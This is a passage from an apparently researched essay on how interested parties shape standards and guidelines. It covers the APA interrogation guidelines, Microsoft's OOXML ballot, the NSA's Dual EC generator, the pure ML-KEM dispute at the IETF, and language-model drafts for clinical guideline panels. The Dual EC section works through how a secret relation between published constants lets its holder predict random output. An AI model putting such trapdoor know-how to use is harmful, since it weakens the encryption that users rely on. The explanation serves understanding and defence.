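Behnke also drafted the task force's report during the three-day meeting. His draft on the second day barred psychologists from advising on techniques that would cause psychological distress, except for a legitimate purpose such as preventing violence. Despite this wide exception, several members from the Defense Department objected. Banks wrote out a replacement by hand, asking psychologists to be "mindful" that the person under interrogation might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful. The new wording, which prohibited nothing, went into the final text.

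Michael Wessells, a Columbia University psychologist without defence ties, tried twice to make the guidelines stricter. He first proposed using the Geneva Conventions to define the key terms, and Arrigo and Nina Thomas, the other two members without defence ties, supported him. Members from the Defense Department replied that they could not publicly oppose their government's reading of the law, and Koocher called international law a distraction. Wessells then asked for clear limits on specific techniques, such as sleep deprivation and stress positions, which force a prisoner to hold a painful posture. The three later recalled that Behnke had promised to deal with specifics in a follow-up casebook, and Wessells remembered him saying it would take four to six months. When nothing had appeared after six months, Wessells resigned.

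Another member, the navy psychologist Bryce Lefever, also wanted the text to give specific guidance on when a psychologist could inflict pain or distress, although he would have drawn the line in a very different place from Wessells. He told the investigators that he gave up when he saw that the association's leaders would not insist on it.

All three members without defence ties accepted the final text, and the association's leaders have cited this as evidence of genuine consensus. Arrigo and Thomas told the investigators that they had felt intense pressure to go along. The promise of a casebook also made it easier for Wessells and Arrigo to agree, because they could treat the report as a first step. A drafter can get a vague text through a committee by deferring the disputed details to a later document, especially if the drafter is also responsible for producing it.

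### Adoption and publicity

Normally only the Council of Representatives, the association's governing body, makes policy, and it was due to meet about six weeks later. On 1 July Levant asked the board to declare an emergency instead of waiting. He explained by email that "APA and psychology are getting pretty well trashed in the media". The Defense Department was also pressing for the document, and a staff member reported that Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld's assistant would be waiting by the fax machine.

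The directors voted by email, without a meeting or a conference call. The law governing the association required every director to consent in writing to such a vote, but Hoffman and colleagues found emailed votes from only 11 of the 12 directors and no signed forms. One director, Diane Halpern, had asked the association to add evidence that torture does not produce good information. Behnke told other staff that the task force might not have been comfortable with such a sweeping statement, and the communications director hoped the suggestion was "dead in the water".

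The day after releasing the report, the association announced that the report set "strict ethical boundaries". Some announcements also misreported how the association had adopted it. *APA Interrogation Policies*, a web page on the controversy, cites a press release that claimed the Council had endorsed the report and an article in which Levant wrote that the Council had approved it.

According to Hoffman and colleagues, Behnke regularly cleared the association's positions and public statements with a senior psychologist in the Army Special Operations Command over the next three years. They also accused him of secretly working with military officials to defeat Council resolutions that would have kept psychologists out of interrogations at Guantanamo. He was also a Defense Department contractor during this period and helped train the psychologists who supported interrogations.

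Most of the acts that the investigators criticised were routine support work, which the association's formal decisions then built on.

| Kind of act | Examples from the investigation |
|---|---|
| Logistics | Putting Dunivin's letter before the selection committee; inviting observers; arranging quick approval by the ethics committee |
| Drafting | Writing the chair's messages and the task force's report; replacing the paragraph on distress |
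| Communication | Clearing statements with the military; describing the guidelines as strict |
| Formal decisions | Creating the task force; choosing its members; approving the text; adopting it as policy |

Behnke helped choose the task force's members but had no vote on the task force or the board. His influence came from preparing what other people read and approved, and a language model can now do much of that work.

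### How strong the case is

The evidence here comes much closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than the evidence of payments to DSM contributors does. An official with a direct interest handwrote the replacement for a restriction, and emails record what several of the people involved wanted.

Two parts of the test remain open to argument. The first is how far the department itself brought about the result, since Hoffman and colleagues describe an association that was eager to please the department for its own reasons. The second is what a balanced panel would have written. The staff's first list had included four military psychologists, and a panel chosen from it might still have approved of assisting with interrogations. But a stricter rule was at least possible, since medical associations adopted policies that keep physicians out of national security interrogations altogether,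 according to the Scientific American commentary *Keep Psychologists out of Interrogations at the Next Guantanamo*.

Hoffman and colleagues rejected some of the critics' more serious accusations. They found no evidence that association officials knew about the enhanced interrogation programme, but said the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided finding out. Critics had also objected to a 2002 change to the ethics code that let psychologists follow a law or an order that conflicted with the code. The investigators concluded that the important changes came before September 2001 and had nothing to do with interrogations. They also credited the task force with rejecting a CIA psychologist's argument that the ethics code should not apply to national security work, and with barring psychologists from treating a detainee while also advising on that person's interrogation.

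### The objections and the lawsuit

Defenders of the 2005 guidelines told the investigators that the criticism was baseless and that the officials involved were American heroes. Banks and Behnke argued that psychologists protected detainees, because they could notice when an interrogator was drifting towards abuse and intervene. Hoffman and colleagues replied that the task force could have limited psychologists to this role, but had also asked them to help make interrogations effective, which would give them a reason not to intervene.

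Behnke also disputed particular points. The investigators thought he had deliberately left the ethics code's "do no harm" principle out of the report's introduction. He told them he could not recall why he had omitted it and did not think it mattered much. He also said the line between proper and improper techniques had not been one of the task force's key issues, a claim the investigators did not find credible.

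Banks replied publicly within two weeks. He complained that the investigation read too much like a "prosecutor's argument to the grand jury", according to *Hoffman Report*, a page on a military psychologists' website. The page links to a Vice News article whose headline reports him as saying that he had been doing the opposite of enabling torture. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues issued a revised version of their *Independent Review Report* (2015) on 4 September 2015, but the dispute continued. Koocher later complained to a journal that a paper on using the scandal to teach ethics was one-sided and failed to mention the defamation case, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site.

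That case began in 2017, when five plaintiffs sued Hoffman, his firm and the association. A court brief by the American Psychological Association (2024) lists the plaintiffs as Banks, Behnke, Dunivin, Newman and Larry James, an army psychologist who had served on the task force. Banks, Dunivin and James pursued the appeal, arguing that the investigators had falsely accused them of promoting torture (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Banks v. Hoffman*, 2023).

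A trial judge dismissed the suit under a District of Columbia law that lets courts end weak cases against public speech early, usually before the parties have to exchange evidence. In 2023, a panel of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals found that the law's limits on exchanging evidence were invalid. The full court unanimously upheld the law in *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025) and returned the remaining questions to the panel.

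On 15 May 2026 the panel reversed the dismissal and ordered the exchange of evidence to proceed. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which supports the defendants, reports that the judges focused on whether a reasonable juror could read a March 2005 guidance document for psychologists as contradicting the investigators' findings. The document matters because Hoffman and colleagues had argued that the department's rules at the time did not prohibit stress positions or sleep deprivation. If those rules were strict, matching them would look much less like permission for abuse. But strict rules would not explain why staff wrote the chair's messages or why the selection committee received Dunivin's letter.

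The panel also did not decide whether the association had republished the investigators' report by sending its Council a link to a web page. The page contained more than 170 links, according to TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that supports the defendants. In June 2026 the defendants asked the full court to rehear the case.

None of these appeal rulings settles whether the investigators were right, and a trial might not settle it either. If the court treats the plaintiffs as public officials, they will have to prove that the defendants knew a statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. The plaintiffs could therefore lose even if the investigators made honest mistakes about them.

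### What the association changed

Three senior officials retired after the investigators reported, and the association reportedly fired Behnke, according to Scientific American. Nadine Kaslow, a former president of the association, apologised for psychologists' involvement in abusive interrogations and for the association's failure to listen to its critics. The American Psychiatric Association's news service reported her apology and said the psychological association planned to re-examine the role of its ethics office. The psychological association had also amended its ethics code to rule out the defence that critics feared, stating that the code "may never be used to justify or defend violating human rights", as quoted by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy.

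In August 2015 the Council voted, with one member against, to bar psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. The policy also stopped military psychologists from treating detainees at Guantanamo. In January 2016 the Defense Department wrote to the association asking it to consider several points about the policy. Some military psychologists wanted to treat detainees again, but in 2018 the Council rejected a proposal to allow it.

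### Ten years to find out

Some task force members had doubts early on. Wessells resigned in January 2006, and Arrigo took her criticisms to the news programme *Democracy Now!* in 2007. But they had seen only the meeting and the email list, so they could not prove who had written the chair's messages or what Behnke and Banks had said to each other in private.

The association opened its files to the investigators and told its employees to cooperate. Over nearly eight months, six lawyers reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. Their report was 542 pages long, according to *Professionalism and Conflicting Interests* (Patel and Elkin, 2015).

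Old emails were the most important evidence, and they survived largely by luck. Some employees had chosen to keep theirs, especially from 2004 onwards, but others had deleted them, and the association had lost data when staff left. Handwritten notes filled some of the gaps. The notes covered the second day of the meeting in less detail, because the group had stopped note-taking near the end of the first. Arrigo had also deposited papers in an archive at the University of Colorado.

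The emails showed who had written a text and why, but Hoffman and colleagues still knew much less about the military's side than about the association's. They could not compel testimony and had no security clearance, and some government agencies had still not answered their document requests when they finished.

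## Two disputed technical standards: Office Open XML and Dual EC

The psychologists' task force wrote 12 guidelines that any member could read in a few minutes. Technical standards can run to thousands of pages or depend on mathematics that most of the committee cannot check, and either the length or the difficulty can help an outsider who wants a particular text adopted. Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, went through ISO in 2008 and was too long for almost anyone to review in the time allowed. A few years earlier the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes as well as designing them, had supplied Dual EC, a standard method of producing random numbers that let anyone who held the right secret predict its output.

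### Microsoft's format on the fast track

Office Open XML is the format Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint use to save files. A rival format, OpenDocument, became an ISO standard in 2006. Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008) pointed out that the same status for Office Open XML was likely to help Microsoft win more government contracts.

Microsoft first took the format to Ecma International, an industry consortium. Two Microsoft employees chaired the Ecma committee, whose members included Apple, Intel and the British Library. The specification grew from 2,000 pages to about 6,000 in committee, and Ecma approved it in December 2006. Only IBM, which backed OpenDocument, voted against it among the 21 members.

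Ecma then used a fast-track procedure that lets certain outside organisations put a finished standard straight to a ballot of the countries in ISO and IEC. This skips the stages in which national experts normally draft and debate the text. Countries first report any contradictions with existing standards, then have five months to vote and send comments. A ballot resolution meeting deals with the comments, and countries can change their votes afterwards.

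Reviewers had only five months for the 6,000 pages of Microsoft's format, Office Open XML. Critics calculated that OpenDocument's 867 pages had received 871 days of review, or about a day per page, and that Office Open XML would have needed 18 years at the same rate.

### New members and the Swedish vote

Each country's standards body decides its own vote, usually after consulting a committee of local companies and other organisations. In several countries, companies could join that committee shortly before it voted. Norway's committee grew from six or seven members to 30.

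In Sweden, a Microsoft employee sent two of the company's business partners a memo asking them to join the committee and vote for Office Open XML in return for "marketing contributions". About 80 per cent of the votes were in favour. The Swedish Standards Institute then annulled the result because one company had broken its rules by voting more than once, not because of the memo. Sweden cast no vote in the international ballot. The institute later required members to take part in a committee's work before they could vote.

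Microsoft itself had told the institute about the memo. Jason Matusow, a director in its standards team, said the employee had acted outside company policy and that Microsoft had retracted the memo as soon as it found out. The company also complained that IBM was running a worldwide campaign to stop national bodies from even considering the format.

Countries treated latecomers differently. Swiss rules allowed them, but the German committee reportedly refused a vote to Deutsche Telekom, which opposed the format, because it had tried to join at the last minute. In Portugal, according to one report, Microsoft's representatives argued that the committee had no room for Sun Microsystems, a supporter of OpenDocument, because there weren't enough chairs.

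The ballot closed on 2 September 2007, and the format narrowly failed. To pass, it needed support from two-thirds of the participating members, the countries that commit to taking an active part in ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. In addition, no more than a quarter of all votes cast, excluding abstentions, could be against it. ISO (2008) announced that the format had met both requirements after countries reconsidered their votes.

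| Requirement | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 66.7% of participating members' votes in favour | 53% | 75% |
| No more than 25% of all votes against | 26% | 14% |

### Five days in Geneva

The ballot resolution meeting took place between the two counts, in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008. Countries had sent in 1,027 distinct comments. Ecma's replies filled 1,600 pages, and delegations had six weeks to read them. A guide to the meeting from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34, the subcommittee in charge, limited attendance to countries that had taken part in the ballot, Ecma's delegation and ISO and IEC officials.

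The meeting had five eight-hour days to settle 1,027 replies, or a little over two minutes for each. Ecma proposed changes to the text in 873 of them, and delegates managed to discuss about a fifth of those. They settled the rest without discussion, using a form on which each delegation could approve, reject or abstain on every change. The delegations had agreed to this method, and it had an advantage, since dropping the undiscussed changes would have left faults in the text that Ecma had already offered to fix. But it gave delegates no chance to hear another country's engineers explain why a proposed fix would not work.

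Countries then had until 29 March to change their votes. The editor was still putting the agreed changes into the text that month, so countries were voting on an unfinished document. Mackie (2008), in *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals*, reported doubts about whether members had seen the final revisions before they voted.

Several countries changed their votes to approval, including the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and Norway. Norway's change was the most contentious, because the staff of its national body overrode most of the technical committee, including every member who had joined before the format came up. Norway's vote alone did not decide the result, because one participating country's vote was worth about three percentage points and the format cleared the threshold by eight.

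### The appeals and ISO's defence

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. According to *ISO TMB Recommends Rejection of OOXML Appeals*, a post on a standards news site, the chief executives of ISO and IEC sent ISO's technical management board a paper that summarised each appeal and answered its arguments. They advised the board not to take the appeals further. The heads of the organisations accused in the appeals had therefore written the summary, although board members could also consult the appeals themselves.

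The chief executives argued that the project had followed the rules at every stage and that national bodies had voted on their own responsibility. An appeal needed two-thirds support on the ISO and IEC boards to go forward, and none got it, according to the official announcement reprinted in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). ISO and IEC published the standard that November.

Other reviewers largely agreed that nobody had broken the procedure. In June 2008 the High Court in London rejected a challenge to the British vote, finding no arguable breach of the national body's rules. Germany's standards body saw no serious breach of the international rules either, but it wanted the fast-track rules changed. That is probably the fairest criticism, because a committee can meet every deadline and count every vote correctly while its members approve text they have had no time to read. Even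 so, when a working group on the rules proposed guidance for future fast-track meetings, it kept most of the practices used in Geneva. This dismayed Andrew Updegrove, a standards lawyer whose firm represented the consortium behind OpenDocument.

ISO lost some goodwill when the appeals failed. In September 2008, government open-source officials from six countries, including South Africa and Brazil, said they would no longer treat an ISO standard as automatically valid for government use. The subcommittee did take over maintaining the format, which Ecma had offered to keep doing. At a 2009 meeting of its working group, five of the 16 people present worked for Microsoft.

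Microsoft's intent was clear, since it lobbied openly for its format's approval, as IBM lobbied against it. The Swedish memo proves that one employee offered an inducement, but not that the company planned the arrival of new members in other countries. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires a result that went against the public interest, and people still disagree about whether this one did. Opponents saw no need for a second standard and expected it to confuse buyers. The British Library and the US Library of Congress supported it, and archivists have an obvious use for a published description of a format millions of people were already using.

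### Predicting Dual EC's random numbers

Encryption keys start as random numbers. Computers usually produce these with a generator, a procedure that stretches a short random value into a long stream of numbers. An eavesdropper who can predict the stream can work out the keys without breaking the encryption itself.

In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard containing four random number generators. One of them, Dual EC, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others. It keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses two published constants, P and Q. At each step it combines the state with Q to produce an output, and with P to produce the next state.

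A small version in ordinary arithmetic shows how this can go wrong. Q is 5, P is 10, and we keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. Whoever chose these constants knows that P is Q to the power of 3 (5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10), and other people don't.

1. The generator's secret state is 7. It calculates 5⁷, which leaves 17, and outputs 17.
2. It calculates 10⁷, which leaves 14, and makes 14 its new state.
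3. An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows the secret exponent calculates 17³. This also leaves 14, so the eavesdropper now has the generator's state.
4. The next output will be 5¹⁴, which leaves 13. The eavesdropper can calculate this and every later output.

The trick works for any state *s*, because (5ˢ)³ is the same as (5³)ˢ, which is 10ˢ.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the exponent by trying 1, 2 and 3. Dual EC used points on an elliptic curve, where the equivalent calculation involves numbers nearly 80 digits long, so people who had only P and Q had no practical way of finding the relation between them. But anyone who picked the secret number first, and used it to calculate one constant from the other, would already know the relation. The generator held back 16 bits of each output, but this left the eavesdropper only about 65,000 possibilities to try, which takes a computer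 very little time.

### How the constants got into the standard

A well-known way to rule out such a secret is to derive the constants by a published procedure, for example from the digits of pi, so that other people can repeat the derivation and see that it left little room for choice. Dual EC's constants came with no such procedure.

People working on the standard noticed the possible trapdoor. In 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked by email where Q came from. A contractor who worked on the draft replied that Q could have been generated more openly, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Early in 2005 two cryptographers at Certicom, who took part in a related US standards committee, applied for a patent describing both the trapdoor and ways to avoid it. The finished standard let users generate their own constants, but products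 seeking federal certification had to use the published ones.

The wider profession heard about the problem in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short talk at a cryptography conference. They had generated their own constants with a known relation and found that about 32 bytes of output was enough to recover the generator's state. They said that somebody could hold the secret for the published constants but that they could not tell whether anybody did, and they were careful not to accuse NIST or the NSA of planting anything.

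NIST left Dual EC in the standard for another six years. Few engineers would have chosen it on merit, but from 2004 it was the default generator in BSAFE, a widely used encryption toolkit sold by RSA Security. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied ever agreeing to weaken its products.

By then Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked thousands of the agency's documents. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. According to one memo, the agency had eventually become the standard's "sole editor". A budget document listed influencing commercial encryption standards among the agency's aims. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC, which it withdrew in 2014.

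The evidence of intent is strong but incomplete. The NSA supplied the constants, resisted a safer way of generating them, had a programme for influencing standards and reportedly paid for the weak generator's adoption. Nobody outside the agency has produced the secret number or shown that the agency kept it. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator once researchers found the possible trapdoor, and called its failure to do so "regrettable". He did not say whether the trapdoor was deliberate.

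Someone else exploited the design in firewalls made by the network equipment maker Juniper, which had used Dual EC with a different Q. In 2015 Juniper disclosed that intruders had tampered with its code, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced its Q with another value in 2012. With the secret for that value, the intruders could have read customers' private traffic.

### NIST's review and its reforms

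NIST's outside advisory committee asked seven experts to review how the agency had developed its cryptographic standards, and published their findings in July 2014. One of them, the computer scientist Edward Felten, concluded that NIST had deferred to the NSA when it should have used its own judgement. He wrote that either of two warnings should have led NIST to remove Dual EC: the possible trapdoor, and evidence that the output was not quite random even to someone without the trapdoor's secret. NIST kept Dual EC both times at the NSA's request.

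NIST could not stop talking to the NSA, because federal law required it to consult the agency and the agency employed far more cryptographers. The committee therefore advised NIST to hire more experts of its own, so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It also called for a more open process with better records. In 2016 NIST adopted a written procedure based on principles such as transparency and balance, with public comments on drafts and regular reviews of old standards.

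Those reviews continue. NIST (2026) describes one that began in May, when its review board asked for comments on guidelines for securing internet connections. The agency published the comments and in November listed the changes it planned to make. Public comment is useful, but it would not have stopped Dual EC on its own, since Shumow and Ferguson had made the essential comment in 2007 and NIST had not acted on it.

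### Votes, volume and trust

Microsoft's format was approved because companies could join national committees late and vote, and because there were more pages and comments than reviewers could properly check, much as in the information capture that Wagner described. These weaknesses are fairly easy to see from outside, because membership lists, page counts and deadlines are hard to hide, and they are also straightforward to remedy. A national body can make new members wait before they vote, as Sweden's did. ISO could allow more time for longer texts and insist that countries see the final version before voting on it.

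None of this would have helped with Dual EC. The relevant part of the text was short, and the committee would not have learned where Q came from by taking more time or adding members. NIST relied on a drafter that knew more than NIST did and had an interest in reading other people's messages. NIST's staff had enough expertise to see what might be wrong, but they could not find out whether it was.

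A less expert committee can still defend itself effectively by refusing any element whose origin the supplier will not explain. It does not have to find the trapdoor or prove bad faith. It can require a derivation that other people can repeat, and leave the element out if the supplier provides none. This is simple for constants, because anyone can check whether the derivation produces the published number. It is harder for ordinary prose, because a drafter can nearly always give a plausible reason for a sentence. Committees that accept machine-written drafts will have the same difficulty.

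### The NSA and post-quantum encryption

Since 2025, critics have accused the NSA of steering another standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical rules for the internet. The dispute is about TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve methods that TLS has relied on, and spies can record traffic now to decrypt later. NIST published a replacement called ML-KEM in 2024, after a long public selection process.

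Many companies run ML-KEM together with an elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker has to break both. The IETF has put this hybrid on its standards track and recommends it. The argument is over a separate document, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), which sets out "pure" ML-KEM, used alone.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein has led the opposition to the draft. On his blog, cr.yp.to (2025), he called it an "NSA-driven document" and compared it to a standard for cars without seatbelts. In *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus*, Bernstein (2026) argued that the draft created security risks and went against the working group's charter. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Andrew (2026) pointed to an NSA employee who had supported the draft in what was reportedly his first message to the group. Some critics base their objections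 on the mathematics rather than the NSA's involvement. In *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, Sardar (2026) prefers the hybrid until a quantum computer can break the older method completely.

Supporters reply that the IETF is documenting an option, not recommending it. Salz (2026) wrote in the same email discussion that the IETF's job is to tell people how to do a thing if they want to do it, not to pick only the best. Dukhovni (2026) quoted a blunter message there, in which the writer said that not trusting the NSA "is not a technical argument". Daniel Apon, who had been NIST's lattice cryptographer while it standardised ML-KEM, also expressed support, as did bodies that write standards for mobile networks and wifi. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that some of the demand comes from government purchasing, because the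 NSA's own requirements favour the pure version.

The IETF's chairs judge whether the group has reached "rough consensus" rather than counting votes, and here their judgement was itself disputed. An internal review, IETF (2025), supported the chairs' judgement that there was rough consensus to take up the draft. After the first call for final objections, however, the chairs found no consensus to publish it as it stood, according to the IETF's *WG Last Call* message. Critics counted the second call as 22 to 21 against.

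After a third call in July 2026, the chairs declared rough consensus, putting support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, the chairs declined to release further analysis. Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible answer but that the chairs should have shown how they arrived at the fraction they published. An appeals board had rejected Bernstein's latest complaint in June, and by autumn the document was with the IETF's editors for publication.

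The public evidence of NSA influence is much weaker here than for Dual EC. The agency has been open about its preference, cryptographers around the world have studied ML-KEM, and Ivezic notes that even the objectors do not claim it is broken. The Dual EC case still affected the text. After the cryptographer and privacy activist Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that ML-KEM reveals some of a generator's raw output to the other side of a connection, the chairs added a warning that cites research on exploiting Dual EC in TLS.

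News from AI laboratories has since given both sides cause for concern. US agencies said that AI labs had found weaknesses in encryption now in use. *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), by the security consultancy Latacora, says this probably means an advance against common elliptic curves, the older half of the hybrid. Anthropic published a new attack on lattice problems, the family of problems on which ML-KEM is based. Latacora notes that the speed-up applies to much larger problems than those ML-KEM uses. It sees no practical break yet and no reason to delay the switch.

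## AI in the writing of clinical guidelines

In the psychologists' ethics guidelines and in Dual EC, people who worked for a government agency with a stake in the outcome supplied decisive parts of the text. Some medical guideline panels now get questions, evidence summaries and draft wording from language models. The published trials of this practice are small, and most were run by researchers who want it to work. But several of the trials record both the model's suggestions and what people did with them, and few committees keep such records for their human drafters.

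### From evidence to a recommendation

A panel using GRADE, a widely used system for grading medical recommendations, starts by stating its question in a fixed form that names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter. A panel on hay fever might ask whether adults with troublesome symptoms do better on a steroid nasal spray than on antihistamine tablets, judged by their symptoms, sleep and side effects.

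After gathering the studies, reviewers combine the results for each outcome and rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if, for example, the studies were badly run, had conflicting results or included too few patients.

Finally, the panel recommends for or against the treatment and decides whether its recommendation is strong or weak ("conditional" in some guidelines). A strong recommendation means nearly all such patients should have the treatment, and a weak one means the right choice depends on the patient. The World Health Organization (WHO) lists four main factors that determine the strength: the certainty of the evidence, how patients value the outcomes, the balance of benefits and harms, and the resources needed. A panel can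 also decline to make a recommendation.

Clinical recommendations depend on patients' values and a health system's budget as well as on trial results. Two careful panels can therefore make different recommendations from the same results, which makes it hard to show that an AI draft has biased a panel.

### New questions for an allergy panel

Experts on the panel usually propose the questions a guideline will answer. For the 2024 guidelines of Allergic Rhinitis and its Impact on Asthma (ARIA), an international group, researchers tried two ways of finding questions the experts had missed. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Development of Health Guideline Questions* (2024) reports the results.

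In one method, the researchers used Google Trends to collect 3,975 different search queries about allergic rhinitis. They picked out those that conveyed a question, partly by hand and partly with a language model, and rewrote the relevant ones in guideline form themselves. In the other method, they told a model to play the role of a patient or a clinician and propose questions directly.

| Method | Questions found | New to the panel | Chosen for the guidelines |
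|---|---|---|---|
| Public search queries, sorted by people and a model | 37 | 22 | 2 |
| Questions written by a model | 22 | 11 | 4 |

The panel had not initially thought of six of its final 39 questions (15 per cent). The model wrote four of them. The ideas for the other two came from people searching the internet, and AI at most helped to find them.

The panel was free to reject all these questions, so its choice of six is reasonable evidence that the two methods improved coverage. It is weaker evidence that the panel needed AI, because the researchers did not compare the model with a simpler alternative, such as asking ten more patients. A model simulating a patient can only reproduce what people have written about being a patient. The researchers also studied only one guideline, and they counted questions rather than changes in treatment.

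Adding questions is a mild way of influencing an agenda, because members can see each suggestion and compare it with their own. Using a model to shorten a long list is riskier, because members might never see what it dropped. In 2026 Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, reproduced guidance that requires people to check any questions a model proposes and warns that the suggestions may be incomplete, irrelevant or biased by the model's sources.

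### Faster evidence reviews

AI could save more time on evidence reviews than on choosing questions. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using Artificial Intelligence in Guideline Development and Implementation* (Chehab, Yao et al., 2025) describes a team that used AI tools to complete a systematic review in 61 person-hours, or about nine working days. The team screened 1,381 papers and included eight. It did not have people check the accuracy of each step, so the 61 hours exclude checks that a guideline panel should require.

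AI could also make some reviews more complete. In quick reviews, one person often screens the abstracts alone, which carries an estimated 13 per cent risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, according to a joint position statement by Cochrane and three similar organisations (Flemyng, 2025). The statement suggests using AI as a second reviewer. This is fairly safe if the model can only return excluded studies to a person for another look, since its mistakes would then waste some time but not remove any studies.

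In January 2026 Gordon Guyatt, who helped develop GRADE, thought that no AI tool for this work was yet user-friendly, trustworthy or affordable enough for widespread use. But in *GRADE Meets AI* he expected such tools to make reviews faster and cheaper, with almost immediate updates (Guyatt, 2026).

Cochrane is testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with its own review teams. It chose them from 48 submissions and says that their selection is not an endorsement. The trial's lead researcher, Gartlehner, discloses in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that RTI International, one of his two listed affiliations, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. This gives the trial a conflict of interest, although he has no personal stake in either tool.

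### Recommendations where the panel made none

A parastomal hernia is a bulge beside a stoma, the opening that surgeons make in the abdomen so that waste can pass into a bag. The European Hernia Society issued a guideline on these hernias in 2017. In *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to answer the guideline's nine questions using GRADE.

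The model received 52 clinical papers, chosen to match the ones the society had used, and two papers on guideline methods. It also received the society's guideline as a framework, with instructions not simply to repeat its conclusions. For each question, the model had to summarise the evidence, rate its certainty and make a strong recommendation, a weak one or none.

The model's recommendations matched the panel's where there were good trials. Both sets included a strong recommendation to place synthetic mesh during the original operation for patients having a planned, permanent colostomy, and both included advice against repairing a hernia with stitches alone. They differed mainly where the evidence was poor. The panel had made no recommendation on any of the points in this table.

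| Point on which the panel made no recommendation | What GPT-5.1 recommended |
|---|---|
| Watching and waiting when a hernia causes few or no symptoms | Weakly in favour |
| Laparoscopic or open surgery | Weakly in favour of considering laparoscopic surgery for suitable patients in experienced centres |
| Where to put the mesh in open surgery | Behind the muscle, when feasible |
| Laying cross-linked collagen mesh on top of the muscle | Strongly against |
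| Biological mesh to prevent a hernia | Against routine use |
| Mesh material for repairs | Synthetic mesh |

Some surgeons would find the model's answers more useful, because they have to treat the patient whether or not a panel gives advice. There is a sensible case for watching and waiting, since many of these hernias never cause trouble and repairs often fail. Śmietański and colleagues say many clinicians already reason this way.

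The strong recommendation against collagen mesh is harder to defend. It rested on one long-term series of patients whose hernias had often come back, and Śmietański and colleagues concede that the recommendation was arguably too assertive. Panels using GRADE rarely make strong recommendations on weak evidence, and WHO has added a chapter on when to do so to its guideline handbook. The model also tended to rate the evidence on diagnosis as low, while the panel often rated the same studies very low.

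Śmietański and colleagues report full or nearly full agreement on six of the nine questions, but their table lists full agreement on four and agreement on the main point of a fifth. They class the other four as partial agreement, which seems generous given that they count a change between "for", "against" and "no recommendation" as a divergence.

The agreement is weak evidence that the model could do a panel's work, because the model was given the panel's answers and may also have been trained on them. The differences are more informative, since the model made recommendations even after being told that the panel had declined to. But the researchers ran the exercise only once, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.1 would do the same again, and they had no second human panel to show how much experts differ. Two of the three researchers, both hernia surgeons who work on guidelines, judged how closely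 the answers matched.

A panel that started from this draft would have to justify staying silent on six points that the real panel left out by default. Some members would probably welcome the draft's answers. Manufacturers would also care about the outcome, because three of the six answers favour one kind of mesh over another. Nothing in the study suggests that a company influenced the model, and the papers it was given could explain its choices of mesh. But a company that wanted to influence a guideline would have a good opportunity on questions where the evidence is too thin to contradict a draft.

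### Eleven models and an obesity consensus

Models can also lend support to a text that experts have already finished. In 2024 the International Federation for the Surgery and Other Therapies of Obesity (IFSO) published 31 consensus statements on combining weight-loss drugs with surgery. Kermansaravi, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications*, told 11 models to answer "agree" or "disagree" to each statement and give a short justification.

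They then averaged the percentage of experts who agreed with each statement and the percentage of models that did. This changed the grade of two statements. All the experts had agreed that there was too little good evidence to recommend the drugs routinely before surgery, but two models disagreed, which lowered the grade from A+ to A. Only 74 per cent of the experts had agreed with a statement on whether the drugs improve the results of endoscopic treatments, which gave it a grade of C. All 11 models agreed with it, so the average was 87 per cent and the grade rose to B.

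No new trial supported the higher grade. The models mostly cited small pilot studies, case series and narrative reviews, and Kermansaravi and colleagues accept that the experts' grade of C was defensible. The averaging gave 11 models as much weight as the entire expert panel, even though several were related or probably shared much of their training material.

The test was also very easy to pass. The published percentages imply that the models answered "agree" about 338 times out of 341, but the researchers included no false or doubtful statements, so they could not tell a model that weighed the evidence from one that tended to say yes. The consensus was already public, and the models may have been trained on it. The researchers had all sat on the panel that wrote the consensus.

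Kermansaravi and colleagues disclose most of these problems and warn that agreement between models and experts is not independent validation, but elsewhere in the article they treat that agreement as further evidence that the consensus was well grounded. The exercise came after publication, so it did not affect the experts' votes. A medical society could still use a result like this to make a disputed guideline look as though 11 outside reviewers had approved it.

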